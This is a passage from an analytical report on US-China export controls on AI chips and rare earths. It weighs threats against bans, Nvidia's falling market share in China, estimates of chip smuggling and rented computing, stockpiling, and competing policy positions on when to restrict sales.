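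| US design software curbs, May 2025 | No | Informal: release rare earths | Yes | Rare earth licences | Documented |
| US affiliates rule, September 2025 | No | No | Yes | China suspended its October controls | Documented |
| Chinese wider rare earth controls, October 2025 | Yes | Informal: withdraw the affiliates rule | Mostly not | US suspended the affiliates rule | Documented |
| US tariff and software threat, October 2025 | Yes | Informal: drop the October controls | No | China suspended its October controls | Inferred |
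| US approval of H200 sales, December 2025 | Not a restriction | None known | Eased an existing ban | Nothing announced | None |
| US data-centre rule, November 2026 | No | No | Yes | Nothing | None |
| Chinese threat of countermeasures, November 2026 | Yes | Withdraw or soften the data-centre rule | No | Nothing | None |

The table counts some concessions twice. In June 2025 China agreed to issue rare earth licences and the United States agreed to lift its curbs on design software, so each side could say that its own restriction had worked. Neither had gained much over its position in March, when both products were for sale. The same is true of the October truce, in which China suspended controls it had announced partly in response to the affiliates rule.

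Judging by what each government had by mid-2026 that it lacked at the start of 2025, China seems to have gained more on export controls. The United States could buy gallium and germanium from China again. China could buy H200s, with permission from both governments, and had gone several months with few new American controls. It also still had its rare earth licensing system, which it could tighten at short notice. The comparison can't be exact because tariffs and soybeans were part of the same negotiations. China's gains looked less secure by December, after Nvidia had stopped shipping and BIS had restricted rented computing.

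China's rare earth controls and the American software curbs were both imposed, not just threatened, and got results within weeks. Both did immediate harm, which the other government could end with a concession it was able to make at once. The earlier chip rules did damage more slowly and weren't tied to any demand. The difference in results may therefore come more from the lack of a demand than from the decision to impose the rules.

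As a threat, China's October controls did at least as well as the controls it imposed in April. They helped get an American rule suspended before the controls' widest provisions took effect, so Beijing won relief without causing a second long shortage abroad. But the April controls probably gave the October threat much of its force, because Washington had seen factories run short of magnets that spring. That is a point in favour of short restrictions that a government lifts once the other side responds.

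However, even a short ban can permanently damage leverage. CSIS reports that Beijing moved funding to Chinese makers of chip-design software during the five-week American restriction, and that its urgency did not fade after the restriction ended. Washington got rare earths moving again, but it also increased competition for the American firms whose products it had withheld. Threatening the same restriction might have affected Beijing's planning similarly, so the whole loss can't be attributed to imposing it.

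China has been less restrained with Japan than with the United States. In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan, and in the first two months shipments of the controlled products fell by 43% and of rare earths by 78%, according to CSIS. Those figures measure harm, not concessions. This difference may mean that Beijing prefers to threaten a government that can retaliate with chips and to cut off exports to one that can do less in return, but two cases are too few to establish that.

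These episodes all belong to one continuing dispute between the same two governments, and each step affected the next, so they can't be used to calculate separate success rates for threats and bans. The largest gap in the evidence is that Washington never publicly offered to keep selling frontier chips in return for a specific change in Chinese policy and then waited for an answer. The closest it came was the software threat of October 2025, which Trump combined with a tariff. So nobody knows what China would have conceded in 2022 to keep buying A100s and H100s, when it had fewer alternatives and had not yet learned to expect further restrictions.

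## How fast China's dependence on American chips is shrinking

China has more alternatives to American chips than it had in 2022, so Washington has probably lost some leverage. How much it has lost depends on whether one counts chips or computing power. American companies have lost most of the Chinese market by number of chips sold, but their designs still provide most of the computing power.

### Chips, money and computing power

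Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Four other Chinese suppliers, led by Alibaba's chip company T-Head, together had 19% of the market. IDC's earlier counts give a rough history, though they may not have included exactly the same products each time.

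| Period | AI chips shipped in China | Nvidia's share | Nvidia's shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.1 million | 85% | 0.9 million |
| 2024 | 2.7 million | 70% | 1.9 million |
| 2025 | 4.0 million | 55% | 2.2 million |
| January–June 2026 | 2.0 million | 34% | 0.7 million |

Jensen Huang describes a steeper fall. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the market before the controls, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). He blames the controls for the loss, so a high starting figure helps his argument.

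By IDC's figures, Nvidia's share shrank by about 24% a year, close to the 30% annual decline in leverage that the earlier example assumed under a ban. But Nvidia sold more than twice as many chips in China in 2025 as in 2022, because it kept designing versions that the rules allowed. It lost share only because the market grew faster. Its shipments began to fall after the H20 ban of April 2025 and Beijing's campaign against that chip.

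In dollar terms, the first controls hardly look like a loss. Nvidia's revenue from China, including gaming chips and other products, rose from $5.8 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $17.1 billion two years later.

A third measure is computing power, which accounts for Nvidia's chips being much faster than Huawei's. David Feith, a former US official, told Congress in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Doubling Huawei's half-year shipments gives about 1.1 million chips a year, equivalent at that ratio to 140,000 to 230,000 of Nvidia's leading chips. Feith also cites lower estimates from the Institute for Progress, which put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s (one of Nvidia's top chips), compared with 6.89 million for the United States.

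Huawei could keep raising its output and still fall further behind Nvidia. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's total computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The 2025 assumption was double the highest public estimate at the time, but IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei chips for that year. Huawei's shipments so far in 2026 suggest that it will fall short of two million for the year.

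Chinese chips reduce the harm of losing American ones, while each better American chip increases what China misses by going without it. But Washington can only threaten to take away chips that China is getting. It has never let Nvidia sell its newest generation to China, so it can offer those chips in return for a concession but can't threaten to withdraw them. As Chinese companies buy fewer American chips, more of Washington's remaining leverage comes from offering to lift a ban.

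The estimated cost of losing American chips depends heavily on how their share is measured. Under the earlier formula for goods that can partly replace one another, with the same illustrative setting, losing them would raise the cost of China's computing by 11% if their share were 34%, Nvidia's share of units. The increase would be 30% if their share were 65%, roughly the share of China's computing power that American designs will contribute in 2027, according to one forecast. The correct input is the share of spending, which probably lies between the two.

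Chinese companies also bought 1.016 million specialised AI processors in the first half of 2026, more than the number of GPUs they bought, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Chinese suppliers dominate that segment, and their customers have less reason to return to Nvidia once they have adapted their software. However, Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, distinguishes the whole market from the training of the most advanced models, where Nvidia keeps its lead.

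### Limits on machines and memory

Chinese chipmakers face two shortages that money alone can't fix quickly, and the first is of chipmaking machines. CFR describes SMIC, China's leading foundry, as stuck at the 7-nanometre generation, several generations behind TSMC. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML makes and which the Dutch government has never let it sell to China. SMIC instead uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

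China is also short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI, a research group, considers this shortage the main obstacle to higher Chinese output, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of this memory, and the US rules of December 2024 cover all three companies.

Huawei compensates by linking thousands of weaker chips into one system. ServerNews reports that it has put more than a thousand of its large Atlas 900 systems into service and plans to release a new training chip, the Ascend 960DT, in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. But Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

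Some of the Chinese hardware also sits idle. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, describes a shortage of advanced computing alongside unused capacity on weaker chips, which she attributes to incompatible software and poor coordination between suppliers and users. Idle chips increase the domestic share of the market but don't reduce the need for Nvidia's chips.

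Blablová and Rahman, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, find that Chinese hardware has been closing the gap on several measures of speed and data transfer, but that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. The narrowing they describe is compatible with Feith's warning that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027, because Chinese chips can approach the American chips of a few years ago while falling further behind new ones. Feith says Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which reached the market in 2026, still lags the H100 of 2022.

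Analysts predict in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* that Chinese chips will reach that share. This would not prove that China had caught up, because Beijing could achieve it by telling companies what to buy. Such a rule would show Washington that Beijing was willing to bear the economic cost of independence, but not that the cost had become low.

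### Where China's computing comes from

According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimates that China now has 4.6 million *H100-equivalents* of computing power from all sources, each equal to one Nvidia H100, and will have 8.8 million in 2027. About 65% of the 2027 figure would come from American-designed chips. The institute expects data centres abroad to supply 2.8 million by the end of 2027, up from one million this year, and smuggling to supply 7% of the total.

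| Source in 2027 | Share of China's computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 32% | 2.8 million |
| Smuggled chips | 7% | 0.6 million |
| American chips bought legally | about 26% | 2.3 million |
| Chinese and other chips | about 35% | 3.1 million |

The last two rows are what remains if all the rented and smuggled chips are American designs. The figure for Chinese chips looks high. If a B300 does the work of up to four H100s, Huawei's total output in 2026 is at most about 640,000 H100-equivalents, so the forecast can be right only if other Chinese makers contribute a lot or production rises sharply in 2027. The forecast also predates the November rule on rented computing.

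All of these totals are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that two teams working separately both estimated China's current computing at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but were confident only to within a factor of ten. They knew least about rented computing and smuggling.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents, probably near the low end. The upper figure is all the rentable capacity that American AI labs leave over, and Chinese companies certainly don't rent all of it. American officials didn't know the amount either. They began to map the practice in August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

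Epoch AI used indictments and press investigations to estimate chip smuggling in two ways, from the chips that leave legitimate supply chains and from the chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip should appear in both estimates. It concluded that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's computing. The institute's 7% for 2027 is about the same number of chips in a much larger total, so its forecast implies that smuggling will add little from now on.

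Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Assuming $35,000 for each chip and its share of a server, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 90,000 chips, so most of Epoch AI's 660,000 must have come another way. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, identifies purchases by Chinese universities as one route and examines who owns an importer that handled $4.6 billion of chips.

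*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the highest recent estimate of how many restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. It estimates that these chips need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, that is around a million chips, which is within Epoch AI's range.

Washington's leverage differs among these sources. A chip Nvidia has sold to a Chinese company keeps working for years after a ban, so a threat to stop sales puts only future purchases at risk. A rented chip stays in Malaysia or another country where American rules can apply, and its owner can cut off the Chinese user within days. Rented computing may therefore be the most useful thing Washington could still threaten to take away. Washington began restricting it with the November rule, without asking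 Beijing for anything in return.

Smuggled chips give Washington almost no leverage while they keep arriving, because Beijing doesn't have to concede anything to get them. Better enforcement would create some leverage, but only if China expected Washington to ease the pressure or sell the same chips legally in return for concessions.

### Stockpiling before new rules

Chinese companies have repeatedly bought chips ahead of expected restrictions. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including around 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. BIS restricted the A800 two months later, before Nvidia could deliver much of the rest of the order.

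Chinese companies then stockpiled the H20. Nvidia shipped more than a million of them to China in 2024, according to TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025). An H200 is almost six times as powerful, so a million H20s match about 170,000 H200s, although the gap is smaller when the chips run models instead of training them. In the first three months of 2025, with a ban widely expected, Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion more. Nvidia delivered about $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the ban stopped it, so most of those orders came too late.

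Chinese buyers had more time to stockpile high-bandwidth memory, because reports of a coming restriction circulated for months before BIS imposed it in December 2024. Chinese customers provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of that year. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that China had obtained about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Huawei shipped about 1.4 million AI chips of all kinds between January 2025 and June 2026. By those figures, the stockpile would have lasted until about the autumn of 2026, so the restriction may only now be causing most of its harm, two years after it started.

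CSIS has reported that Huawei also obtained more than two million processor dies from TSMC by ordering through other companies. Unlike purchases made before restrictions took effect, these orders broke American rules, but they gave Huawei a similar reserve. Each 910C contains two dies, so the dies were enough for about a million chips that SMIC did not have to make.

Chinese chipmakers bought machines on an even larger scale. China's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2023 and almost $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. Much of the money went into factories for ordinary chips, which China needs anyway, so only part of the increase is stockpiling. But some machines can make both ordinary and advanced chips.

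One researcher, in an interview summarised by TBPN Digest, proposed a government team that would identify bottlenecks six months ahead and act before companies can stockpile. That would help if the goal is to deny China the technology. A government that wants a concession has to give notice, but it can threaten to restrict something that is hard to store, such as access to rented computing.

### Whether the controls sped up substitution

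China's push to make its own chips appears to have begun before the 2022 export controls. Its national chip fund, set up in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, raised another 204 billion in 2019. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei had all announced their own AI chips by 2019, and SMIC was already making simple 7-nanometre chips in 2021.

But they don't show what would have happened without any American restrictions. The United States banned ZTE in 2018, restricted Huawei in 2019 and put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, so China's progress just before October 2022 was partly a response to earlier controls. Only the plans made before 2018 are clearly independent of them. The third round of the national fund, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, as much as the first two together. The new controls may have encouraged Beijing to raise that much, but the fund had also grown between its first two rounds.

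Patent data also suggest that dependence was falling before the chip controls. Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei measured how much American and Chinese inventions built on each other. They found that China's technological dependence on the United States rose in the first decade of this century and fell in the second, while the two countries' technologies became more integrated overall. The study covers all fields of technology, so progress in batteries or telecommunications can hide a lack of progress in chips.

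Other researchers have compared Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted companies, with conflicting results. Some find that listed companies increased research spending and filed more patents, while others find that their inventions became less valuable. The comparison is difficult largely because unlisted chip companies also prepared for restrictions once they saw a competitor listed, so they don't show what would have happened without a threat. If both groups increase their research equally, the comparison will find no effect even though export controls changed both groups' plans. Washington also tends to list the most capable companies, which might have filed more patents anyway.

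Matteo Crosignani of the New York Fed and three co-authors compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls with other American firms. The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that no rule covered, and lost about $130 billion in combined market value. The economists found no evidence that these suppliers replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries. Most of the cases predate the 2022 chip rules, but the result suggests that some substitution starts because American sellers leave, even when Chinese buyers would have preferred to keep buying from them.

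China's own export restrictions provide clearer evidence. Laura Alfaro and colleagues found that after China limited rare earth exports in 2010, industries outside China that depended heavily on rare earths produced more related inventions and exported more than industries that used little of them. That comparison is better than one between listed and unlisted chip companies, because an industry that hardly uses rare earths had little reason to prepare. But a manufacturer can often redesign a product to use less of a metal, which is much easier than building a rival to TSMC.

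Fear of a ban made Chinese companies stockpile American chips but led few of them to switch to domestic ones, which also suggests how they would have responded to a threat alone. In 2024 they knew that Washington might tighten the rules again, and Huawei's chips were on sale, yet they still bought over a million H20s. Nvidia's share fell by 15 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, when it could still sell cut-down chips, and by 36 points over the next year and a half.

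The H20 ban and Beijing's campaign against the chip both contributed to the second drop. Without the ban, Beijing would have had less reason for its campaign and less support from Chinese companies. It might still have started one if Washington had only threatened a ban, since Chinese officials had for years wanted companies to buy more domestic chips.

Extra customers could not have raised Chinese production much in the short run, because shortages of chipmaking machines and memory already limited it. The sales gave Huawei and its competitors money to invest, and more programmers began writing software for their chips. But the equipment controls held back the factories. China has therefore probably moved to its own chips sooner than it would have under a threat, while making fewer and worse ones than it would have with free access to foreign machines. A government that mainly wanted to keep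 China dependent would have restricted the machines first and kept selling chips for longer while threatening to restrict them.

### Five positions on when to restrict

One position is that the United States should deny China chips early, while the gap is wide. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) connects this position to *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and others argue that the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing. If AI systems begin to develop their successors without human help, a small lead could become decisive, and any leverage Washington had saved for 2030 would matter little.

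Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and rented computing, together with an end to H200 licences, would raise the American lead in computing from six times to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the lead would be 17 times if Chinese chip production is weak and five times if it is strong. If Washington instead makes a deal and lets Chinese companies rent computing from American cloud providers, Rhodium Group estimates that the lead would peak at seven times in 2027 and fall by 2030 to five times with weak Chinese production or three times with strong production.

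These scenarios can be used to test the claim that strict controls backfire. If strict enforcement turned weak Chinese production into strong production, about the worst its critics predict, the lead in 2030 would be fivefold. That is the same lead as under a deal with weak production, and it would have been larger until then. Controls could still backfire after 2030, or if they pushed Chinese production beyond Rhodium Group's optimistic case.

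Scarcity adds to the argument for denying China chips. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that while chip factories can't meet demand, every chip sent to China is one fewer for American AI companies. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, proposes exporting American computing widely but not to China, which would limit the commercial loss. The best evidence for denying chips early would be a clear sign that less computing holds Chinese AI back, but the evidence is mixed. ServerNews reports the Institute for Progress's estimate that the United States has 16 times as much computing for training AI as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag may grow to nine months after the latest restrictions.

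Huang and his supporters argue that selling older chips preserves China's dependence, because a Chinese company that can buy a good Nvidia chip has little reason to help Huawei improve a worse one. The H20 purchases of 2024 support this point. The sales also pay for Nvidia's research. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress, counters that H200 sales would give China better chips than its companies can make, and in much larger numbers, supplying the capability that Washington wants to deny.

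Beijing can also limit China's dependence on American chips. Analysts quoted in The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026) said Beijing allowed purchases that summer to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as its aim. The case for selling American chips to preserve that dependence would be stronger if orders for Chinese chips fell whenever American ones were available. There is no sign of that so far in 2026, when Huawei's shipments rose by more than 80%, but the H200 was hardly on sale in China during those months.

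Nvidia has a stake in how fast China's dependence is thought to be shrinking, and that stake goes beyond the revenue from any single chip. Huang says that his company lost the Chinese market because of the controls and that China is "right behind us", and he can use both claims to argue for selling more. Nvidia also knows more than outside researchers about who buys its chips, so its figures are useful but hard to check. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that Huang told Congress in December that the company had broken no trade laws. Nvidia's board had just reinstated him after hearing from senior government officials. If Beijing concludes that the largest seller has that much support in Washington, it will take threats to stop sales less seriously.

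Supporters of denying China chips have commercial interests too. American AI companies compete with Chinese ones, and they would pay less for chips if China bought fewer. Estimates from people with no financial stake in the policy deserve more weight, though a commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong.

Washington could let the permitted level rise over time by allowing sales of chips that stay a fixed distance behind the best American ones. Supporters can argue that a fixed limit becomes obsolete as Chinese chips approach it, because it then protects Huawei from competition without denying China anything. A moving limit would keep American chips attractive and give companies on both sides a rule they could plan around. But an old chip can still do dangerous work, and a buyer can link many of them together. The gap between the permitted chip and the best American one also matters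 less than how the permitted chip compares, in performance and price, with the best Chinese chip that buyers can get in quantity. A permitted chip only has to be slightly better than its Chinese rival to preserve some dependence, so one several times better, as the H200 may be, gives away much more capability than it needs to.

One view is that Washington should **hold controls back as a bargaining chip**, continuing to supply something valuable and stating what would make it stop. Rhodium Group's deal scenario suggests that computing rented from American cloud companies could serve this purpose, because it would remain under American control. The policy makes most sense if China rents a large share of its computing from these companies and can't replace it quickly. The forecast that this share will reach 32% by the end of 2027 supports the policy, but that figure reflects light regulation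 and will be smaller if the November rule works.

Rhodium Group considers it necessary under either approach to close off smuggling and unregulated rental, because otherwise China can get the same computing without a deal. Chinese companies also need money to use any computing Washington offers. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, told a House committee that both limited capital and export controls hold back Chinese AI labs. Alibaba plans to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Access to unlimited American computing would therefore be worth less to China than the gap in computing suggests, and Beijing would presumably concede less for it.

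Chatham House argues that chip controls are a poor bargaining tool and that Washington overrates the value of both withholding chips and trading them. Smuggling spreads as demand grows, better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware, and a country may gain more from using AI quickly than from having the best model. Chatham House proposes combining limits on training with controls on access to models and cloud computing, in coordination with allies. The strongest point in favour of this view is that Chinese models lag only slightly behind American ones despite the enormous gap in computing power.

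The lag may be small partly because of *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Distillation reduces the computing a follower needs, but it requires a leading model to copy, and American companies are trying to prevent it. If they succeed and the lag grows, chips mattered more than they seemed to. Feith also notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained about a shortage of computing. They might exaggerate to win subsidies or licences, but companies that no longer needed American chips would be unlikely to keep smuggling them.
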